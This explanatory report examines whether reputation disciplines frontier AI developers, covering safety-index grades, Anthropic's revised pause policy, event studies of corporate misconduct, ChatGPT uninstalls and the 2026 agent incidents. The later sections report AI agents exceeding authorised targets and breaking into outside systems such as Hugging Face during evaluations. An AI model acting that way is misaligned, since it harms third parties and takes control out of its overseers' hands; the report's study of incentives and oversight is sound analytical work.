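Restaurant chains have a similar problem with their franchisees, who run branches under the chain's name. *The economics of franchise contracts* (Klein, 1995) explains that franchisees don't take the chain's profit into account, and that a continuing premium gives them a reason to behave. A franchisee that lets the chain down can lose this premium along with its franchise. A developer with closed weights can likewise cut off a company that misuses its model. A developer that has published its weights can object to how a host uses the name but can't take back the weights.

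### What a company's safety grade measures

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the most detailed regular scorecard of developers. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July on 37 indicators in six areas. Staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, against fixed standards rather than on a curve. They could weight the indicators within an area as they liked. The Institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the six area grades.

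The table shows the overall score, from 0 to 4.3, and the grades for two areas. "Current harms" covers safety tests of the models and matters such as privacy, incidents and military use. "Information sharing" covers what the company discloses, which voluntary schemes it has joined and its stance on regulation.

| Developer | Overall | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B− | B+ |
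| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | C− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | C− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | D− | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | D− |

Someone choosing a model by the overall grade would prefer Meta to Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, but both Chinese companies did better than Meta in the area that includes tests of the models themselves. Only four of the 37 indicators are benchmarks of how models respond, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform.

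A company with good but private practices could fairly object that the Index marks it down for secrecy. The Institute concedes that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are true. Its indicators for voluntary commitments include whether a company signed the EU's code of practice and whether it reported to a G7 scheme. Such steps are easy to verify but are weak evidence of how carefully the company tests a model.

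Changes in rank are also hard to interpret. xAI fell from fourth to seventh between the winter and summer editions. It may have become less careful, but it also failed to return the questionnaire for the first time since the first edition, and the Institute had added two indicators and a new panel member.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, the Index's highest-ranked company, had recently withdrawn its best-known safety promise. Its original 2023 policy, quoted by PC Gamer, said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

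Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, replaced this with narrower promises. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead and can't make a strong case that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and it hasn't yet matched them. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when Anthropic is likely to be most tempted to hurry.

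Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change:

- Tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company may be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. A report by the research organisation RAND calls its highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

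The policy adds that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic says it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher safety levels loosely, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

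These are serious arguments against pausing alone. They are a weaker excuse for having promised to, because Anthropic says it recognised from the start that it probably couldn't provide some of the later safeguards by itself and hoped governments would help by then. In its favour, it announced the change openly and before reaching the higher levels.

Anthropic now says that its willingness to pause depends on what its rivals do, so users should not treat it as a commitment type on pausing, meaning a developer that would keep its promise even against its own interests. Its new promises are more believable because they are easier to keep, but users will also learn less about the company from seeing it keep them.

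The damage may extend to other developers. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some have stopped trusting safety promises from any AI company. This resembles Tirole's group reputation, but the other companies earned some of the distrust themselves. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Anthropic still received a B− for its safety framework, so a buyer who saw only the grades would not know about the withdrawn promise.

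Anthropic has since slowed down without a binding promise to do so. By July, it had added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in situations its formal commitments don't cover. On 30 November, its chief executive Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved early training of its next one from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

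The leading American developers are often only a few months apart, as Mathur notes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, so a six-week delay is a real competitive disadvantage. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. The delay is some evidence that the company will slow down voluntarily. It is weaker evidence about what Anthropic would do if a much longer pause meant losing its position.

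Version 3.0 could produce a more useful record. Outside reviewers will examine some of the Risk Reports that Anthropic must now publish every three to six months, and can publish their disagreements. Anthropic also sets itself public goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met one in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards. But Anthropic set this goal and judged the result itself, so the outside reviews should count for more.

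### Does a developer's record predict its next model?

The Index doesn't test whether companies with better grades go on to release safer models. A researcher could test this by recording each company's grade before a release, running the same safety tests on every new model, and checking whether using the grade predicts the results more accurately than a forecast based only on the company's previous model. With nine companies, the correlation between grades and test results would have to exceed about 0.67 to pass the usual 5% significance test. More editions of the Index would help, but repeated results from the same company aren't independent.

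A developer's reputation may be a poor guide to how a particular model behaves. In a single year, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which often went beyond its authorised target in the company's own tests, and GPT-6 Astra, which never did. A single grade for OpenAI could not have predicted both results. A developer's record is probably a better guide to what it does for every model, such as announcing updates or publishing test results.

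Even that record becomes less useful as the company changes. If the people who ran its safety tests leave, the company's habits may change even though its name doesn't. A company can also improve in ways its earlier record can't reflect. Mathur reports, for example, that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. New companies have no record, and heavy spending on training shows only that they have something to lose.

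The developer's work is also getting harder. Anthropic notes that its models were essentially chat programs when it wrote its first policy in 2023, but they now run code and use computers. A company that was good at preventing rude or dangerous answers may be less good at supervising a model that acts on its own.

Rapid progress also gives a developer less reason to stay honest, because it can lose its customers however well it behaves. Suppose there is a 50% chance each year that a rival's better model takes all the developer's business. In the earlier example, the premium needed to keep the developer honest then rises from 4 cents to 48 cents per ledger, because it has less expected future income to lose by cheating.

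Finally, many products don't disclose which model they use. If a hotel's booking assistant invents a refund policy, guests will blame the hotel, and they can't warn users of other products built on the same model. They also can't use the developer's reputation to predict what the assistant will do, and their complaints put no direct pressure on the developer. The hotel or its software supplier may still know whose model it is, though, and can switch to another.

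## Do AI incidents cost frontier developers enough to change what they do?

A developer's reputation gives it a reason to be careful only if customers or investors react when its models fail. Customers may not react if they never hear of the failure, don't know whose model caused it, or find the model too useful to give up. Economists have studied reactions to failures at ordinary companies for decades, mostly by looking at share prices.

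### How much misconduct costs ordinary companies

An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's value. Researchers use earlier data to work out how the company's shares usually move with the market, and from this they calculate an expected return for the day of the news. Then

abnormal return = actual return − expected return.

Suppose a developer's shares usually move 1.2% for every 1% that the market moves. On the day a newspaper reports an incident, the market falls 1% and the shares fall 5%. The expected return is −1.2%, so the abnormal return is −3.8%. If the company was worth $500 billion, the news cost its shareholders about $19 billion. Researchers often add up the abnormal returns over several days, because news can leak early or investors can take time to react.

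Part of this loss reflects the fines, compensation and repairs that investors expect the company to pay for. If these come to $4 billion, the remaining $15 billion is an estimate of the reputational loss from customers, lenders and suppliers trusting the company less.

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 firms that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pursued for misstating their finances between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per firm. Estimated losses from damaged reputation were more than 7.5 times the legal penalties, which would be over $176 million for a firm with the average penalty.

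By contrast, companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, according to Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), so little of the loss can be attributed to reputational damage. The study covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 but had fines for only 148 of them, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, also titled *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis and got the same result. In more recent data, share prices fell less and the reputational penalty was still insignificant.

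The difference probably depends on who the victims are. A company that deceives investors will need to raise money from investors again, but people who live downstream from a polluting factory may never have bought anything from its owner, so they have no business to withdraw.

AI incidents can harm customers or third parties. If Folio misdirects a payment, it harms a customer who can leave. If an agent breaks into another organisation's computers during a test, the victim may not be a customer. The developer's customers might still worry that the company is careless with their data too, but they have less reason to leave than if they had lost money themselves.

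The amount an incident costs a developer affects how much it will spend on prevention. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious incident from 10% to 5%. It pays for itself only if an incident would cost the developer more than $400 million. If an incident does $1 billion of damage but only $100 million of that falls on the developer, the developer would lose money on the safeguard even though it would be worthwhile for society.

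Some recent studies find even smaller reactions. *Are CSR incidents truly bad news?* (Chen, Doukas and Zhang, 2025) found no robust effect on share prices from incidents involving companies' social responsibility, and suggests that the falls in earlier studies may have had other causes. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a preprint covering 2012 to 2022, found no significant effect across the market after allowing for larger price swings around incidents and for the tendency of shares to move together. Reactions can still differ between companies when the average effect is small. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) found that investors reacted more negatively when the public expected the company to protect people's data.

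### When rivals gain or lose

An incident can also hurt the company's rivals. In 2015 investigators found that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that cut emissions during official tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich et al., 2023) estimates that the scandal lowered what American buyers would pay for other German makers' vehicles by an average of $2,057 and cut those makers' annual sales by 34.6%. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) puts the fall in sales at 23.5% after counting buyers who switched from Volkswagen to other German cars.

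BMW and Mercedes lost sales because of Volkswagen's conduct, as in Tirole's theory of group reputation. Other AI developers could suffer in the same way if the public concludes from one company's incident that nobody can control these systems. They could instead gain if customers think the problem is specific to that company.

In two other cases, a rival gained. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, the Boeing 737 made up 48% of combined 737 and Airbus A320 family deliveries in 2018, 9% in 2020 and 31% in 2024. But regulators had grounded the 737 MAX after its two crashes, so much of the fall would have happened even if airlines had still trusted Boeing. The diabetes drug Avandia may be a closer comparison, because doctors could still prescribe it. After a 2007 study and an official warning linked it to heart problems, its share of prescriptions within its drug class fell from 56% to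 19% among Medicaid patients in the north-eastern United States. Doctors could easily switch because a similar drug was available.

AI developers' customers can also switch to similar products. A person can change chatbots in minutes, but a company like Folio's maker would have to test the new model and rewrite its prompts.

These effects on rivals make event studies of AI news harder to interpret. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) warns that a rival's gain can distort the industry index that analysts use to calculate a stock's expected return. Suppose a developer's stock falls 5% on bad news and the news lifts an index of its rivals by 2%. An analyst who expects the stock to follow the index would attribute a 7% fall to the news, when the true effect was 5%.

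### What share prices did after AI incidents

The best-known fall in share price followed a factual error in Google's promotional material for its Bard chatbot in February 2023. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of failures by language-model products, says the error contributed to a $100 billion drop in the value of Google's parent company, Alphabet. But Microsoft had announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine the day before the drop, so investors may have worried more about competition than about the error, and a single day's share price can't separate the two effects.

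Alphabet's shares fell by more than 4% in one day in February 2024, after Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people because some were historically inaccurate. The shares returned to their earlier price within weeks, whereas they took about three months to recover after the Bard error. A quick recovery is consistent with a small loss of reputation but doesn't prove it, because the shares might have risen further without the incident. Google kept developing both products, and Bard became Gemini.

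*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a much larger effect. Five US financial firms had an average abnormal return of −21.04% after AI incidents, while the industry lost 0.13% over three days. With only five firms, one very bad result could produce most of that average. If one firm had fallen 80% for some other reason, the other four would have needed to fall only about 6% each.

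Investors also seem to care about some kinds of AI risk more than others. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles into topics, compared news about each topic with share returns, and found that the evidence that investors price AI risk varied by topic. One topic was closely related to AI governance and regulation, and heavy coverage of it tended to mean that policy was becoming clearer. A developer's share price may therefore depend more on what an incident implies for regulation than on how much harm it did.

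AI incidents often harm the deployer, the organisation that offers the product to the public, rather than the developer. Deployers in *RealHarm* include a delivery company and a car dealership that had put chatbots on their websites. Almost 90% of the incidents in the collection damaged the deployer's reputation. About a fifth of those cases had severe consequences, and the deployer often took the system offline. The sample contains only failures that somebody publicised, so it can't show how often a failure does any damage.

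*When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) describes a California law firm that had to pay $31,000 after it submitted a document with invented legal citations. The penalty gives lawyers a good reason to check a model's answers, but the model's developer has a reason to improve them only if the lawyers complain, switch or refuse to pay.

### Users who left ChatGPT

In early 2026, users reacted visibly when OpenAI announced a deal with the US Department of War after Anthropic had declined a partnership with it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replaced Anthropic on a contract worth up to $200 million. No model had malfunctioned, so users were reacting to the company's conduct.

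As Lee (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, the analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that 295% more Americans uninstalled ChatGPT on Saturday 28 February than the day before, and that one-star reviews rose by 775%. It also estimated that Claude had more US downloads in a day than ChatGPT for the first time on 2 March.

| Measure in the United States | ChatGPT | Claude |
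|---|---|---|
| Downloads on 28 February, compared with the day before | −13% | +51% |
| Daily users on 28 February, compared with the day before | −13% | +5% |
| Daily users on 1 March, compared with the day before | −5% | +8% |
| Website visits on 1 March, compared with a week earlier | −17% | +6% |

These percentages can make the departures look larger than they were. If one user in 1,000 normally uninstalls the app each day, a fourfold rise would mean that only four in 1,000 did so that Saturday. People also use some apps less at weekends, so comparing a Saturday with a Friday can exaggerate the change. Lee puts ChatGPT's daily US users only 2% below the previous week's level, and its worldwide users rose by 3% on the Monday. The ChatGPT app still had about 60 times as many users as the Claude app.

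Claude was also gaining users before the dispute. It had climbed from 124th place in the US App Store on 28 January to first by 28 February, and Fortune mentions Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements. A recent feature that let people import their memories from other chatbots made switching easier. The Pentagon deal can't explain all of Claude's rise, but it probably sped it up, since downloads jumped on the days of the announcements.

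Even a small lasting loss of users could have mattered to OpenAI. Its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief, so losing 1% would cost it $200 million a year, as much as the whole contract could bring in. Sensor Tower's figures end on 3 March, which is too early to tell whether the users came back.

### The agent incidents of 2026

The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of harms involving AI, groups several incidents from May to July in which agents acted on accounts, infrastructure or other outside systems. Some happened while developers were evaluating their models. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

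In OpenAI's case, the victim disclosed the incident first, when the model-sharing site Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during an evaluation. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated separately and found that about 700 agents had taken part.

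OpenAI then changed its plans several times:

- On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI had paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that didn't meet its stricter controls.
- On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and Axios reported that it would rewrite its safety rules. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.
- On 3 September, it began to release GPT-6 Astra.
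- In late September, it paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Press Trust of India linked this to a new incident on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.
- On 28 September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

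If the reports about GPT-6.1 are right, GPT-6 Astra's clean record of staying within such limits was a poor guide to how the next version would behave. By November, OpenAI was again releasing new products, including its healthcare version of Astra.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured evaluations dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. It said on 31 August that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September it disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters. It still released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same.

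Meta and Google also became more cautious. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that it had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, though he implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and initially restricted access to it. Neither step is clear evidence of what an incident costs, because a company may delay a model or restrict access for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power.

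OpenAI's revenue doesn't seem to have fallen. News reports put its annual rate above $40 billion in mid-August and near $70 billion in late September, although the higher figure came from unnamed sources. Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Reuters cited a source who put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, but that was too soon after the company's disclosure to show any effect.

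OpenAI's revenue can rise even if the incidents cost it business. If revenue grew by 70% but would have grown by 80% without them, the company lost an amount equal to 10% of its starting revenue. Measuring that loss would require a comparison group, just as an event study compares a company's share price with the market. Rivals would be a poor comparison group if they had incidents of their own or took OpenAI's customers.

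The clearest loss in the public record is time. OpenAI halted training for weeks and gave up a planned release. It chose to do both, so these steps show how seriously it took the problem, but they don't measure how much customers or investors punished it.

### Why did OpenAI and Anthropic slow down?

Fear of losing customers is one possible reason among several. The table compares what each explanation would predict with what happened.

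| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost trust | Cancelled contracts or lost users before a pause | OpenAI's reported revenue kept rising |
| Investigations | Changes that follow officials' requests | OpenAI's August pauses came before a senator opened an inquiry in September, but a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry had already begun |
| Staff pressure | Internal protests or resignations before a pause | A researcher left Anthropic in September with a public warning, after the company's summer pauses |
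| Expected regulation | Changes that match proposed rules, including at companies without incidents | OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, and six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September |
| Security need | Pauses that cover the dangerous work and end once safeguards are in place | OpenAI and Anthropic mainly paused training and testing, and both went on releasing models in September |

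Security concerns probably explain most of the pauses in August. A developer whose agents have just broken out of an evaluation has good reason to stop similar work, even if customers never find out, because the agents could do it again the next day. OpenAI later said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, which fits this explanation.

Security alone doesn't explain what the companies did. OpenAI could have repaired its evaluations without publishing a technical report, and Anthropic could have done so without inviting evaluators into the company. These steps make more sense if a company also wants to reassure customers, staff or officials. But the public record can't show which of these groups mattered most.

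The FTC's inquiry is particularly hard to interpret. Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure can't have caused it. The inquiry may still have influenced OpenAI's response, since the company would have known that officials might ask for its records.

Anthropic's shares rose on 30 November, the day of a pause that, by Amodei's account, followed no incident. That rise is no easier to explain. Investors may have expected the pause to prevent something worse or to make strict regulation less likely, in which case caution was profitable that day. But they may have been reacting to other news.

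Dated internal records would help separate the explanations. If engineers asked for a pause within hours of finding a breach, and managers agreed before anyone outside knew, publicity can't have been the cause. If managers refused until a large customer threatened to leave, lost trust would be the better explanation. Outside evaluators who work inside a company might see such records, but would probably need its permission to publish them.

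A researcher could also compare incidents that became public with similar ones that didn't. Suppose a developer paused the affected work for an average of 4 days after private incidents and 15 days after public ones. The 4 days would be an estimate of what security required, and the other 11 of the effect of publicity. The comparison would be fair only if the incidents were equally serious, but more serious ones are more likely to become public.

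Companies have changed course after AI incidents, usually under outside pressure. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples of such changes and attributes them to regulators, courts or the press. The robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Snap added safeguards to its chatbot.

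### Do penalties discourage disclosure?

If incidents damage a developer's reputation, the developer has a reason to prevent them, but also a reason to hide them, because people can't react to incidents they never hear about.

Let S be what it costs a developer to report an incident, H what it costs if outsiders discover one that it hid, and d the chance that they do. Reporting is cheaper when S < dH, or

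d > S/H.

Suppose reporting an incident costs a developer $10 million in lost business, and being caught hiding it costs $40 million. Reporting costs less on average if the chance of discovery is above 25%. If the government also fines developers $60 million for every incident it learns of, reported or not, reporting costs $70 million and being caught costs $100 million, so the chance of discovery must be above 70% for reporting to cost less. If the fine applies only to hidden incidents, reporting still costs $10 million and being caught costs $100 million, so the threshold falls to 10%.

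A heavier penalty for incidents therefore encourages prevention but discourages disclosure, unless the penalty for hiding them also rises. Some kinds of failure are also easier to discover than others. An organisation has a good chance of noticing a break-in, as Hugging Face did, but users are much less likely to notice that an update has made a model slightly more flattering.

The order of events in July is compatible with this reasoning. Anthropic announced its incidents two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, when journalists and security teams had started looking for others. It may have expected somebody to find its incidents anyway. Or it may have searched its own records because of OpenAI's case and promptly reported what it found. Knowing when Anthropic first learned of each incident would help distinguish these explanations.

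Publicly traded US companies must already tell investors about risks a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the companies' SEC filings from before and after each incident. Half of the incidents involved a kind of risk that the company didn't disclose either before or afterward. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%).

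Disclosure depended on the kind of harm. The filings covered 67% of incidents in which systems failed, made errors or came under attack, but only 2% of those that harmed society more broadly, for example through disinformation. As with pollution, few of the people affected can make the company pay. But the share of incidents involving an undisclosed kind of risk fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

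These figures use a lenient definition of disclosure, which includes general warnings about a kind of risk. Language models did most of the classification, although people checked samples of it. The comparison also leaves out companies that don't file with the SEC, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

A general warning can be useful to a company even if it tells customers little. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Jiang and others in which share prices reacted less to incidents if the company had already disclosed the risk. A company can therefore reduce a later fall in its share price by listing every risk it can imagine. Similarly, after the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to disclose cybersecurity risks regardless of how exposed they were, and the disclosures became less closely linked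 to later breaches.

Filings also seldom change much after an incident. When a company had already disclosed that kind of risk, it left the wording unchanged in 45% of cases and made only general edits in another 44%. Meta's annual report of January 2026 warned of errors and other problems with AI agents but didn't acknowledge that any had already occurred. A company can get into legal trouble for presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the misuse of users' data, and Yahoo's successor paid $35 million over a data breach that Yahoo had failed to disclose.

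*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC state which AI incidents companies must report, using its 2023 rule on cybersecurity incidents as a model. The paper's examples include systematic model failures, major outages and errors that require repairs for many customers. A clear list would make silence riskier, because a company could no longer claim it didn't know an incident was important enough to report.

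The SEC's test for disclosure is whether an incident matters to investors, so a very large company can leave out incidents that would be serious for a smaller one. An incident that costs $100 million would matter to investors in a $1 billion company but hardly at all to investors in Alphabet. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities regardless of the effect on investors, but it doesn't require them to tell the public. Officials can therefore punish a careless provider without customers getting the information they would need to judge it.

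Publishing safety records can reduce harm. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. But mines are easier to compare than AI developers, because injuries are hard to miss and inspectors visit every mine.

A developer that watches its agents closely will discover incidents that a less careful developer overlooks. Suppose two developers each have ten incidents a year, and one detects and reports eight while the other detects and reports only two. Customers who count reports will think the more watchful company is four times as dangerous. They need to know how closely a developer monitors its agents, and whether anyone outside the company has checked, before they treat a lack of reports as a clean record.
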